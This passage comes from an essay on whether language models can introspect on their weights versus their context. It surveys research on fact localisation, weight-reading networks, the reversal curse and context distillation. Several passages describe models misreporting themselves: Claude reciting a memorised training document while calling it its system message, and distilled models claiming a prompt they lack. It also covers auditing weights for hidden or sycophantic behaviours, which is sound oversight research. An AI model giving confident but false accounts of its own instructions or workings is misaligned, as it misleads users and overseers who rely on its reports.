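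The role of the MLPs may also depend on the model. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) reproduced the older result in GPT and Llama models, but found that attention in the early layers contributed more than the MLPs in models based on Alibaba's Qwen. Their evidence for this is somewhat mixed, because cutting off those attention layers barely reduced the effect in one test. They attributed this to the test and got clearer results by blocking the output of attention altogether.

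In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) most directly challenge the idea that a fact is stored in one place. They tested which layers a model needs to get from "Angela Merkel" to the fact that her mother tongue is German. They sent the vectors for her name through only a few chosen layers, and gave the skipped layers activations from a prompt about Bill Gates instead. If the model still answered "German", it didn't need the skipped layers.

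They did this for 2,000 facts each in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. A fact typically needed several layers, often with gaps between them. For about 80% of facts, they also found a different set of layers, usually longer and deeper, that gave the same answer. They don't know whether the models ever use these alternatives in a normal run. Still, they call the view that facts sit in specific MLP layers "simplistic and misleading".

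I don't think this fully overturns the earlier work. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) repeated the noise test on four models and again found that early and middle MLPs matter most at the end of the subject's name. That result is an average over many facts, so it can hold even if any single fact depends on several layers and has a backup. But researchers who can record every activation and edit every weight still disagree about where a model stores a fact. The model's answer doesn't help them, because "German" looks the same whichever layers produced it. If the model adds that it "looked this up in its memory", it writes that too without any record from the lookup of which weights took part.

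### Why influence is not access

The weights shape every word a model produces, so in one sense the model has access to them. Naphade and colleagues define "weight introspection" as reasoning about how the parameters shape computation regardless of the current input, and compare it to a person knowing that they are bad at names. A model might well know something like this about itself. But people learn that they are bad at names by forgetting names, not by inspecting the connections between their neurons, and a model could likewise know such a thing without having inspected its weights.

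Singh and colleagues' comparison with reflective programs helps separate the two kinds of access. Suppose a shop's till runs an ordinary Python function that multiplies a price by 1.2. The function uses 1.2 in every sale, but if you enter a price of 50, it only returns 60. Python also lets a program look up the constants inside a function, so a programmer could add a line that finds the 1.2 and prints "I multiply prices by 1.2". If someone changed the number to 1.3, the message would change too. A standard transformer multiplies by its weights but has no such way to look them up.

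Singh and colleagues add that an activation doesn't represent something just because it varies with it. One of their examples is the bimetallic strip in a thermostat, which bends as the temperature changes. They argue that calling the strip a representation of temperature adds little unless the system uses it as a stand-in for temperature. The case that activations represent a model's weights is weaker still. The strip bends because its two metals expand at different rates, and those rates affect every reading the thermostat gives, but it has no reading for the rates themselves.

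Later layers receive activations, which depend on the weights, so a network could in principle work out its own weights. In the small network, a component that received both the input 1 and the hidden value 2 could divide the hidden value by the input to recover the weight. In Llama 3 70B, though, each hidden unit adds up 8,192 products. To solve for one unit's weights, a component would need at least 8,192 different input vectors and the unit's value for each. Later layers don't receive those values, only a total to which all 28,672 hidden units in that MLP contribute.

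A model could perhaps learn something less exact from such totals. If someone doubled a weight and didn't compensate elsewhere, the activations in later layers would usually change, and this might affect the model's output. But the model might still not report the change correctly. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a simple classifier could detect tampering from the activations of models that did no better than chance when asked about it.

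Singh and colleagues suggest testing whether a state inside a model represents something or merely responds to a cue that usually accompanies it, by separating the thing from the cue and seeing which one the state follows. The symmetries make this test possible for a single weight. Rescaling a hidden unit changes its weights but not the MLP's output, so every later layer receives the same vectors. Any state in those layers that seemed to represent the old weight will stay the same even though the weight has changed.

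## What happens if the weights are supplied as input

A model can't quote its weights in an ordinary chat because they aren't in its context, but a tool can give it access to them. Suppose Llama 3 70B runs as an agent that can open files and run programs on a computer that holds its own weight file. It could write a short script that loads a matrix from the fifth layer and prints the entry in row 12, column 300. The printed number would then be text in its context, and the model could copy it as it would copy a code word from a system prompt.

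The answer would be correct, and it would change if the file did. If a developer reordered the hidden units and saved the result, the script would print the new entry. But the script reads the number from the file, not from the weights running at that moment. If someone replaced the file with another model's weights while Llama was running, the agent would report those weights as its own. The report therefore fails Lindsey's requirement that the influence on it be internal.

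Using a script to read its own weights file doesn't give a model privileged access, since an engineer or a different model could run the same script. Most commercial models can't do this, because the companies keep the weights on servers that the models' tools don't reach.

### How much text the weights would make

A model can easily look up one weight supplied as input, but reading all of them is hard because they don't fit in a context window. At four tokens per weight, 70 billion weights take up 280 billion tokens, enough to fill 280,000 context windows of a million tokens each.

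Four tokens per weight is a rough middle value. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) reports token counts for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on a network with 13,586 weights. Numbers with three decimal places took 4.63 tokens each, and the same values written as whole thousandths took 2.63. At those rates, the 70.5 billion weights of Llama 3 70B would fill between 185,000 and 326,000 windows. Three decimal places would also lose much of the detail in a large model, where many weights are close to zero, and more digits would take more tokens.

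Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists a million tokens for Claude Opus 5.5, but some models have larger windows. A third-party guide, *Claude's 1M Context Window*, lists 10 million tokens for Meta's Llama 4 Scout. The weights would still fill 28,000 windows of that size. At the $4 per million input tokens that Kundu paid, reading the weights once would cost about $1.1 million.

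The model would also see only a tiny part of the network at a time. One window holds about 250,000 weights, enough for roughly ten of the 28,672 hidden units in a single MLP. To connect a unit in layer 5 with one in layer 60, the model would have to rely on its notes from earlier windows.

### Having the numbers, summarising them and understanding them

An agent doesn't need to read every weight to learn something about them. The easiest fact to get is how many there are, because this depends only on the sizes of the layers, which a model's configuration file normally lists. Kundu's network has 128 inputs, two hidden layers of 64 units and 18 outputs, with one added constant for each hidden unit and output:

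$$(128\times64+64)+(64\times64+64)+(64\times18+18)=13{,}586$$

The agent could do the same sum for Llama without opening the weight file at all.

It could also run code over the whole file and read only the results, some of which reveal a good deal. *WARP* describes a method that estimates from a model's weights what mixture of subject areas it was trained on. At best, its average error for each area's share was 0.046 for BERT and 0.104 for GPT-2, where the shares add up to 1. Another method, in *svd on weight differences for model auditing*, takes the difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and the original's, and keeps only the strongest component of each matrix. On test models with hidden behaviours, it succeeded 85–98% of the time when the behaviour came from training on synthetic documents, but only 18–38% of the time, close to the baseline, when it came from training on transcripts.

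Understanding what even a single weight does is harder. The procedure in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) runs a model twice on the same text, once normally and once with the chosen weight set to zero. A language model then proposes rules for when the weight matters, based on the places where the predictions differ most. The procedure tests each rule by switching the weight on and off accordingly. The explanation comes almost entirely from running the model, because the weight's value alone reveals very little about its role.

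### What language models can read from a table of weights

Large language models may get more from such a table than people do. On 2 November 2026, Rikiya Takehi of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and his collaborators claimed that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had worked out from a network's weights that the network played Pong, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains*. Astra named the right game for all four small networks they tried, though their prompts helped by labelling what each kind of input stood for.

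Kundu repeated the experiments with Claude Opus 5.5 on new networks and got mixed results. Claude recognised all ten untrained networks as untrained and named the right Atari game in 14 of 20 attempts. With three small language models, whose weights it could analyse with code, it found the attention head that did the copying in all 15 runs. But in all 15 runs it said the training text was English, which was true of only one of the three models. Takehi's group had reported six correct answers out of six for Astra on a similar test. Kundu had padded the networks for simple control tasks so that different tasks had the same shape, but Claude still usually named a well-known task with the same number of inputs and outputs as the network.

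Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, found a similar pattern with image classifiers of about 125,000 weights, which Claude Opus 5.5 read as text without tools. Some were trained on CIFAR-10, a popular dataset of small photos of animals and vehicles. Claude identified the dataset with about 90% confidence and noticed that the output weights fell into two groups, which matched the animals and the vehicles. Ahmed then moved the vehicles to different output positions. Claude still found the two groups, but it named the classes by their usual order, so it mistook the airplane output for the bird output. When Ahmed scrambled the values within each array, the network did worse than random guessing, but Claude's best guess was still CIFAR-10, with 45% confidence.

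Most of Ahmed's results come from single runs, but the scrambled network clearly shows the danger of trusting a model's account of its own weights. A model that opened its weight file could easily use what it learned about transformers in training to write a convincing account that would have been much the same if the numbers had been scrambled.

Size is another obstacle. In *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026), Liu and Yang found that Astra, without tools, read networks of 353 weights reliably but did worse on networks of 3,457. Llama 3 70B has about 20 million times as many weights as the larger of these networks.

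With code, a model can handle much larger networks. Kundu had Claude compare pairs of fine-tuned models with 100 million weights each, one honest and one sycophantic (prone to flattering the user or agreeing too readily). Claude picked the sycophantic one in all six attempts. Astra had failed all four attempts on the original version of this test, and succeeded only when it had access to how the models' attention responded to prompts. But Claude's six attempts covered only three pairs, and a model that guessed once for each pair and repeated its guess would get all six right one time in eight.

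Improving a model doesn't require a full understanding of it either. Kundu also let Claude edit Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model that often got stuck in repetitive reasoning. Given ten batches of practice problems to run the model on, Claude raised its score on a maths test from 6.7% to 51.4%. All of Claude's edits acted at the output, for example by changing how likely the model was to write "Wait", so Claude didn't need to know how the layers between input and output did mathematics.

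### Networks trained to read other networks

Researchers have also trained networks specifically to take weights as input. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang et al., 2026) describes a field that treats trained models as data, as other fields treat images or text. Symmetries are one of its main problems, because a network that reads raw weights may learn differences that don't affect the trained model's behaviour.

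In *W2T*, Han, Neri and colleagues (2026) addressed this problem for LoRA adapters. They converted each adapter into a standard form that is the same for every pair of small matrices with the same product, then trained a transformer on the result. After training on thousands of adapters for a Llama model with 3 billion weights, the transformer predicted how accurately other adapters for the same task would answer science questions, with an average error of 0.32 percentage points. It did much worse at identifying which emotions appeared in the single short text used to train an adapter, scoring 61% on a measure where guessing gives 50%. Without the conversion to a standard form, performance on a test with image models fell sharply.

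Other readers answer questions in words. *LoRAcles* describes language models fine-tuned to take an adapter's weights as input and explain what the adapter does. The largest is for Llama 3.3 70B, and the training sets contained up to 100,000 adapters. An adapter is too large to supply as text, since a typical one for an 8-billion-weight model has about 22 million numbers, or some 87 million tokens. *LoRAcle*, a version for a 30-billion-weight model, therefore compresses the change in weights into a set of vectors and inserts them into the reader's activations.

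LoRAcles can detect some hidden behaviours, but they often hallucinate and mostly report the most noticeable changes. Even the LoRAcle for the 70-billion-weight model receives only the changes from fine-tuning as input, which is far less data than the full set of weights.

Swadha, Shekar and colleagues (2026), in *From LoRA to Language*, compared reading an adapter with running it. Each adapter encoded a document of instructions for some task, which they tried to recover. From the weights alone, one network picked the right document out of 237 candidates for all 37 test adapters. But when they trained networks to generate the document from the weights, only about one bit of information about its content reached the output. The generated documents covered at most about 23% of the key instructions, and covered just as much when the networks were given the wrong adapter.

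Running the adapter inside its model, with a small added writer, recovered 39–44% of the instructions, compared with under 2% when the wrong adapter was used. But the method depended heavily on how the adapter had been trained, recovering only 1–2% of the instructions from adapters that had learned the behaviour without ever having to reproduce the document.

Swadha and colleagues attribute the difference to what each reader has to learn. A reader that gets only numbers must learn to work out what the network would do with them, whereas a reader that runs the adapter gets that behavior automatically. A model already runs its own weights, but an outsider with the files can run them too.

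### A network that outputs its own weights

All these readers receive the weights from outside. Chang and Lipson (2018), in *Neural Network Quine*, tried to build a network that could output its own weights without receiving them. A quine is a program that prints its own source code. Short quines exist in many programming languages, so a system can contain a full description of itself without contradiction.

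A neural network can't output all its weights at once, because a layer with 100 inputs and 50 outputs already has 5,000 weights. Chang and Lipson therefore had the network output one weight at a time. The input is a coordinate that identifies a weight's position in the network, and the output should be that weight's value. The coordinate is a list of 20,100 numbers, one for each weight, all zero except for a single 1. A plain position number would work badly, because small changes in the input tend to produce small changes in the output, and neighbouring weights can be very different.

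Connecting 20,100 inputs to a hidden layer of 100 units takes about two million weights, a hundred times as many as the network was supposed to output. Chang and Lipson made these connections random, fixed them before training and excluded them from the weights the network had to output. The quine therefore describes only its trainable part, which has two hidden layers of 100 units.

Training minimised the total squared error over all coordinates $c$:

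$$L = \sum_{c}\left(f_\Theta(c)-\Theta_c\right)^2$$

Here $\Theta_c$ is the weight at coordinate $c$, and $f_\Theta(c)$ is the network's answer. The same weights appear on both sides, so every training step also changes the correct answers. Ordinary training reduced the loss from 90.16 to 32.10. Chang and Lipson reduced it to 0.86 by repeatedly replacing all the weights with the network's own predictions and then training it again. The average error per weight was then about 0.0065, compared with 0.067 before training.

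The small error is partly misleading because a network whose weights are all zero can predict them perfectly by always outputting zero, and replacing weights with predictions pushed the network towards this solution. Chang and Lipson judged that the training steps between replacements had kept the weights at a normal size, so the result was not trivial, but the copy was still only approximate.

A version trained both to describe its own weights and to recognise handwritten digits got 90.41% of the digits right, against 96.33% for an identical network trained only on digits. Its description of its own weights improved early in training, then got worse because training favoured the digits.

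The quine shows that a network can be trained to output its own weights, at least approximately. But it doesn't look them up, so reordering its hidden units after training would make many of its outputs wrong. Ordinary fine-tuning would cause a similar problem in a language model that had learned to output its weights, because each update would change the weights without necessarily correcting the model's output to match.

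## The same information placed in the prompt and in the weights

A developer can paste a sentence into a model's prompt or fine-tune the model on the same sentence, then ask the same question in each case. This allows a fairer comparison of the model's access to its prompt and its weights, even though the two are very different.

### Facts that work in only one direction

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, did this with invented celebrities, whose names and descriptions GPT-4 made up so that earlier training couldn't have covered them. For 30 celebrities, every training sentence gave the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". For another 30, the description came first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". Each of these facts appeared in 30 phrasings. A third group of 30 celebrities appeared in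 both orders, in separate documents, to give the model a chance to learn that such sentences can be reversed.

They fine-tuned GPT-3 on all this and questioned it in new wording. These are the results for the largest version, with 175 billion weights, in per cent of exactly correct answers:

| Order of the sentence | Trained on it, asked in the same order | Trained on it, asked in reverse | Sentence in the prompt, asked in reverse |
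|---|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7 | 0.1 | 100 |
| Name, then description | 50.0 | 0.0 | 100 |

The 50% is partly due to scoring, since a description is harder to reproduce exactly than a name. The prompt test also included three worked examples, which the fine-tuned models didn't get, but an unfamiliar format can't explain the zeros. Berglund and colleagues also compared the probabilities of names in 12 fine-tuned models of four sizes, and their statistical tests didn't detect a higher probability for the right name than for a random wrong one. A small GPT-3 fine-tuned on a larger set of 40,000 documents still scored 0.0% in reverse.

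GPT-4 showed a similar gap with real people. It named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when asked about those parents, it named the celebrity child only 33% of the time. For example, it named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but failed to name him as her son. This evidence is weaker because outsiders don't know what GPT-4's training data contained, and OpenAI may have trained it to avoid questions about private individuals. But Llama models without that kind of training had the same gap.

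The likely cause is how training changes the weights. Training on the text "Daphne Barrington is the director of..." makes the description more probable after the name. It doesn't reward the model for producing the name after the description, so the change may work in only one direction. Berglund and colleagues offer this as a sketch of an explanation. It fits the earlier picture of an MLP as a set of patterns with associated outputs, and it fits the fact that Meng and colleagues' edits don't carry over to the reverse direction. When the sentence is in the prompt, both halves are present as text, so attention can start from whichever half the question repeats and find the other.

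A model needs the right cue to recall a fact from its weights, so the order of the training sentence matters more than it would if the model could search its weights as it searches its context. A model may answer "I don't know" when asked who directed "A Journey Through Time", yet easily produce the title when someone mentions Daphne Barrington. An answer that denies any knowledge of something is therefore weak evidence about what was in the model's training data.

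### Learning a dataset from context or from training

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues extended the comparison from single sentences to whole datasets in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025). They put a training set into the context of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, and separately fine-tuned the same model on it. In the test using Berglund and colleagues' celebrities, the model had to assign the highest probability to the right name out of four. It was nearly always right with the data in context and nearly always wrong after fine-tuning, which is worse than guessing. Fine-tuning had taught it to produce certain celebrities' names as answers, and it ranked those names higher whatever the question.

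The gap was smaller in other tests. In-context learning still did better than fine-tuning at reversing nonsense statements such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". On syllogisms, fine-tuning did somewhat better than chance, perhaps because some valid conclusions also follow a familiar word pattern, but in-context learning did much better. The largest test used 2,200 short articles about an invented world of 110 categories, modelled on real animals and objects but with made-up words. Here fine-tuning alone produced some correct reversals. If the training data says that birds include eagles and that eagles have wings, the model can also infer from the wings that eagles are birds. Neither method did well on categories about which the data gave only one fact.

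To narrow the gap, Lampinen and colleagues had a language model work out consequences of the training data in context, including rephrasings and reversals, and added its output to the fine-tuning set. Fine-tuning then scored close to in-context learning on the celebrity test and higher on several others. The original data already implied the added sentences, which put the facts into forms that the model could later retrieve. The researchers tested only Gemini, and much of the material was nonsense, which may have affected in-context learning and fine-tuning differently.

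Later work supports the view that direction matters and that training can fix reversal failures. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) found that models trained on both orders had nearly identical accuracy in each direction. It attributes the failures to word order, since the models understood what it means to invert a relation. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) claims to overcome the problem just by changing the training data, even in a one-layer transformer.

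A model that passes such a test may still not have a single, two-way record of the fact. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, studied training methods that hide words anywhere in a sentence and have the model fill them in. These methods improved performance on reversals, but only if the training made the model predict the entity it would later have to name. The activations suggested that the model had stored the forward and reverse facts as separate entries. A person who learns that Uriah Hawthorne composed a piece doesn't seem to need to learn separately who composed it.

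### Training a model to behave as if it had a prompt

Developers sometimes use context distillation to move the information in a prompt into a model's weights. As *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) describes it, the same language model serves as both "teacher" and "student". The teacher receives a prompt $c$ and the user's input $x$, while the student receives only $x$. Training changes the student's weights until it answers as the teacher does.

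*On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) has the student write the replies and penalises it where the teacher would have found them unlikely. In simplified form, training minimises the average of

$$\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y\mid c,x)$$

over inputs $x$ and the student's own replies $y$. The average is zero when the student gives every reply the same probability without the prompt as the teacher does with it. The developer can then leave the prompt out, which saves the cost of processing it every time.

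The student retains the behaviour that the training inputs brought out in the teacher. Suppose one developer's prompt is "Answer in one sentence and don't mention prices" and another's is "Keep it to a single sentence. Prices are off limits." If both prompts lead the teacher to the same answers on all the training inputs, both students get the same training, and nothing in their weights can show which prompt was used. The wording is lost unless the teacher's answers to some of the training inputs depend on it. That would explain why Swadha and colleagues recovered so little from adapters that had never had to reproduce their document.

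The student can also misreport where an instruction is located. If a training input is "What are your instructions?", the teacher may truthfully answer that its system prompt contains an instruction not to mention prices. The student learns to give the same answer with no system prompt in its context. It does avoid mentioning prices, but its claim that the instruction is in its system prompt is false.

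*Doc-to-LoRA* sets a higher standard for success. The model must be able to use the information in $c$ as if $c$ were still in its context. An adapter can have enough space for this. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) points out that fine-tuning can store at most the number of bits in the weights it trains, and that in full fine-tuning the new data shares this space with everything learned before. But an adapter with 22 million 16-bit numbers has room for 352 million bits, and a document of 14,000 tokens, from a vocabulary the size of Llama 3's, needs at most 238,000. The adapter could hold the document more than a thousand times over, if training rewarded the model for learning the exact words.

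### The document that Claude could recite

In late 2025, a user named Richard Weiss asked Anthropic's newly released Claude Opus 4.5 for its system message and got it to recite a long text from its training. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about language models, Weiss explains that he was used to Claude models inventing sections of that message. But Opus 4.5 sometimes listed a section called "soul_overview", which seemed oddly specific. He generated the response ten times, and the only difference was one missing parenthetical remark.

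WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Confirms ‘Soul Document’ Used to Train Claude 4.5 Opus Character* (2025) reports that the recovered document was about 14,000 tokens long and described Claude's character and values. Anthropic had used it in supervised learning, where a model trains on examples of the text it should produce, not as a system prompt. Gizmodo reported that Amanda Askell, a philosopher at Anthropic, confirmed that the text was "based on a real document" used in training. She added that such extractions may not be perfectly accurate but are largely faithful, according to Particle.news' *Anthropic Confirms Claude 4.5 ‘Soul’ Text Came From Internal Training Guide*.

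This is an exception to the idea that training leaves only a general influence. A model can sometimes reproduce trained text at length, and accurately enough that outsiders learn something true about how a company trained it. Weiss's repeated runs were a reasonable sign of memorised text, since a model that makes up a long passage will usually vary the wording. They weren't proof, because software that always picks the most probable token would also repeat an invention exactly. Someone with the original had to confirm the match. Anthropic published a full "constitution" for Claude in January 2026, but Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, notes that it is over 35,000 tokens long, more than twice the length of the text Weiss recovered. Readers therefore can't use it to check his version line by line.

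Claude also presented the text as part of its system message, where the document had never been. The text was largely correct, but a reader who trusted the answer would have been misled about its source.

When Claude recites a document from memory, it repeats thousands of times the process that produces "Seine" after "Paris lies on the". Once Claude has written the opening, that text is in its context and serves as the cue for the next sentence. Claude does this without inspecting its weights or receiving a stored copy of the document.

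Reordering the hidden units in Claude's MLPs would not change the recitation, so the recitation is not evidence of how the weights are arranged. If the copy used in training had a wrong word in it, Claude could recite that word as fluently as the rest. A model that misquotes its context still has the original to compare against and may correct itself if asked to look again, whereas a model reciting from training can only generate the passage again.

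### Which source an answer came from

If the prompt says that the capital of France is Rome and the model answers "Rome", the answer fairly obviously came from the prompt. The source is less obvious when the prompt seems unrelated to the question. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) gives the example of a model that can name the director of *The Dark Knight* until someone puts a passage about medieval poetry before the question. It cites 2024 experiments in which, in over 60% of such cases, six models stopped giving the answer they had learned in training, whether or not the added text was relevant.

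Researchers can partly trace how a model chooses between context and memory by changing its activations. In *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026) gave models the same false claims with different levels of stated authority. Swapping certain activation values between the high-authority and low-authority versions reproduced 30–68% of authority's effect on the model's choice, while swapping other values did almost nothing. The activations therefore contain information that a model could in principle use to report on its sources.

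Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, tested whether models could report something of this kind. They gave Llama and Gemma models questions with a false suggestion, for example that Infiniti QX cars were made by Fiat rather than Nissan. To find out how strongly each answer was present inside the model, they took the activation vector $h$ at one position and layer and inserted it into a separate run on the text "Sure, I'll tell you about x", in place of the vector for "x". If the model then wrote about Nissan, that vector scored 1 for Nissan, and otherwise 0. An answer's "belief dominance" is its average score over the $N$ positions and $L$ layers:

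$$\text{BD}(b)=\frac{1}{N L}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\psi(h_i^{\ell},b)$$

Here $b$ is the candidate answer and $\psi$ is the score of 1 or 0. The measure gave sensible results. Without a false suggestion, the true answer led the false one by a median of 0.45 in Gemma and 0.61 in Llama. When the prompt asserted a false answer, the median lead fell to 0.21 in Llama and to −0.35 in Gemma, where the false answer now led. Adding the activations of the losing answer also shifted the model's final choice towards that answer in 67–85% of cases on factual questions, compared with 50% by chance.

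In the self-report test, each model received 30 questions labelled with its own score as 1 (low), 2 (middle) or 3 (high), and then had to label new questions. The prompt called the label a "brain activation" score and didn't explain what it measured. The models labelled 42–54% of factual questions correctly, compared with 33% for guessing. On a harder task about which noun a pronoun refers to, Llama barely beat chance.

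Singh and colleagues then asked whether anything about the model's inner state was needed to do this well. They trained simple classifiers on the token-table vectors of just two names from each question, such as "France" and "Rome". The classifiers didn't see the rest of the prompt, so they had no information about who claimed what. The table gives the share of correct labels:

| Model and score to predict | The model itself | Classifier with two names |
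|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, true answer | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3 70B, false answer | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Gemma 3 27B, true answer | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 3 27B, false answer | 0.42 | 0.50 |

The classifiers matched or beat the models every time. Singh and colleagues suspect that the classifiers were picking up something simple, such as how common the names are. The classifiers could learn from up to 450 examples, while the models had only 30, so a classifier held to 30 might well have done worse than the models. But the control was meant to test whether the labels could be predicted without access to the model's later activations. The classifiers had no such access and were at least as accurate as the models, so the original scores don't show privileged access.

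Yalon and colleagues had also run a test that a classifier of the input can't pass. They left the text unchanged and injected an activation that encoded the false answer. Gemma's predictions of "high" for that answer rose from 17% to 47%. Singh and colleagues reply that the model may be computing some function of the two names, which the injection disturbs. That seems right, because if Gemma were judging how famous Fiat is, strengthening "Fiat" in its activations would raise that judgement too. The result shows that Gemma's labels depend on its activations, which is true of every output of a language model.

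Even an accurate report of belief dominance wouldn't fully identify an answer's source, because an answer can be strong inside the model due to the prompt, training, or both. When a prompt correctly says that Infiniti belongs to Nissan, both sources support the same answer, so the answer doesn't show which one mattered. A user can test this by running the model again in a fresh chat without the sentence and seeing whether the answer changes. The model can't do this within a single forward pass because it has no second run to compare with. If it says "I knew that already", it may be right, but it hasn't tested the claim.

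### Prompts as temporary weight updates

Some researchers describe a prompt as a kind of weight update, which seems to undermine the distinction between reading a prompt and reading weights. If a prompt changes the weights for the length of a conversation, and a model can quote its prompt, then perhaps it can read some of its weights.

The mathematics behind this idea is sound. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, considered what happens when attention passes its result to an MLP. Let $a$ be the attention result for some token without the prompt, $a'$ the result with it, and $W$ the first weight matrix of the MLP. They looked for a change to $W$ that would have the same effect as the prompt, so that $(W+\Delta W)\,a = Wa'$. The smallest such change is

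$$\Delta W=\frac{W(a'-a)\,a^{T}}{\lVert a\rVert^{2}}$$

where $\lVert a\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of $a$. A small example, with the usual simplification that leaves out some of a transformer's connections, shows how this works. Take

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\0&3\end{pmatrix},\qquad a=\begin{pmatrix}2\\0\end{pmatrix},\qquad a'=\begin{pmatrix}2\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

With the prompt, the MLP computes $Wa'$, which is (4, 3). The formula gives

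$$\Delta W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1.5&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad W+\Delta W=\begin{pmatrix}2&2\\1.5&3\end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying this new matrix by $a$, the result without the prompt, also gives (4, 3). Everything after this step would be the same, so the model could write the same next word with the prompt deleted and the matrix changed. Dherin and colleagues extend the result to stacked layers with the missing connections restored. There, the prompt's effect also includes a change to some added constants. They tested this on a ten-layer transformer trained to continue simple numerical patterns, and the two calculations agreed to about one part in a million.

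The paper states that the model never performs the second calculation. A forward pass with a prompt computes $Wa'$ and leaves $W$ unchanged. The paper calls the update $\Delta W$ "implicit" because it appears only when someone runs the model with and without the prompt and works out the difference.

The update also differs from token to token. Suppose the same prompt changes another token's attention result from (0, 2) to (1, 2). The original matrix turns (1, 2) into (5, 6), so a patch for this token must turn (0, 2) into (5, 6). The patched matrix from the example turns (0, 2) into (4, 6), as the unpatched matrix does, so the first token's patch has no effect on the second. Dherin and colleagues conclude that, for transformers in general, no single fixed update can exactly replace a prompt. *When Thoughts Become Memory* draws the same contrast between a context, whose effect the model recomputes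 for every query, and a fine-tune, which is one fixed update.

Dherin and colleagues averaged over up to 100 sample queries to find a single patch that approximately replaced the prompt for all of them and worked reasonably well on new queries. They tested this only on a single-layer model and simple numerical tasks. In similar tasks, fine-tuning on the examples in a prompt moved the weights in much the same direction as the implicit updates, so the comparison with training has empirical as well as algebraic support.

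The equivalence covers the output for a given token and context, and it gives the model no way to read its weights. When a model quotes the code word from its system prompt, a suitable $\Delta W$ could produce the same output, but the model could no more state an entry of $\Delta W$ than an entry of $W$. In the example, the result (4, 3) does not reveal that 1.5 was in the lower left corner, or that the matrix had changed at all. The chat does not change the weights on disk, and nothing from it carries over to a new conversation without the prompt.

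Test-time training changes the weights by running training steps on text the model has just received, usually on an adapter, before the model answers. Context distillation can serve the same purpose, but according to *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026), training separately on each new text is too slow for interactive use. Like *Doc-to-LoRA*, the paper's own method tries to avoid this delay. It uses a single mapping, trained in advance, that converts new contexts into a form the model can use directly.

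If the software then removes the text from the context, the model is in the same position as GPT-3 after Berglund and colleagues had fine-tuned it. It may answer many questions about the text correctly, fail on some because they reverse the order in which the text states a fact, and recite passages only where the update preserved the wording. If the software keeps the text in the context, the model can quote it directly. Someone who uploads a contract to such a system and asks for clause 14 word for word can't tell from the reply whether the software kept the text in the context, and would need to compare the clause with the original to check it.

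## Where a model's statements about itself come from

When a model tells a user who made it or how it solved a sum, it writes the sentence as it writes any other, from its weights and the text in its context. The facts in the sentence usually come from one of four sources: general text about AI in the training data, extra training on the model's identity, the system prompt, or conclusions the model draws from its own earlier output. This is what each source can contribute to three common questions:

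| Source | "Who made you?" | "What is your knowledge cutoff?" | "How many parameters do you have?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| General text about AI | A company that people often write about | The cutoff of an older model | A published figure for another model |
| Identity training | The developer's name | A date, if the examples include one | A figure or a stock reply, if the examples include one |
| System prompt | A name, if the prompt gives one | A date, if the prompt gives one | A number, if the prompt gives one |
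| The model's own output | Very little | A guess based on the latest events it can describe | Almost nothing |

General text is a poor source of facts about a new model because developers collect most of it before the model exists. It contains far more about earlier models, so a model with no other training could easily introduce itself as a famous predecessor. A model can also misidentify itself if its developer trains it on conversations that another company's model produced, since some of them may contain sentences like "I was made by OpenAI". The forward pass has no step that checks the name against the facts, so the model can give a wrong name as fluently as the right one.

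Developers can correct a wrong name with training examples that give the right one, or by putting the right one in the system prompt. The training and the prompt can conflict. Suppose a bookshop runs a commercial model with the prompt "You are Aria, the assistant of Northwind Books". When a user asks who made it, the model may name the bookshop, although the prompt only describes it as the bookshop's assistant. If the model gives the same name without the prompt, the name probably comes from training, but this doesn't show which kind of training.

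The knowledge cutoff is the date after which the training data contains little or nothing. A model has no list of its training documents in which to look up this date. It can try to recall recent events and see where its knowledge runs out, but this tends to give too early a date. People keep writing about a given month for years afterwards, so the training data covers the last months before the cutoff thinly. Putting the cutoff date in the system prompt avoids the problem, as long as the developer updates it when a new model replaces the old one.

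Reordering hidden units doesn't change how many parameters a model has, so the symmetry argument doesn't rule out a model reporting that number accurately. But an ordinary forward pass doesn't count the weights, so the number has to come from somewhere else. If Llama 3 70B outputs that it has 70 billion parameters, the number may come from its name.

Models can also be wrong about more basic facts about themselves. When Comșa and Shanahan asked Google's Gemini Pro 1.0 to estimate its sampling temperature, it usually replied that it didn't have one, although "traditional language models" did. In some replies it confused the setting with body temperature. It did agree that it was a large language model when asked directly.

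### Guessing the temperature from a sentence

Sampling temperature makes a good test because the developer or user can set it separately for each conversation, so the model can't have learned the current value in training. The model also can't answer by imitating human accounts of introspection, since people have no such setting. The temperature $T$ changes how the software turns the model's final scores $z$ into probabilities:

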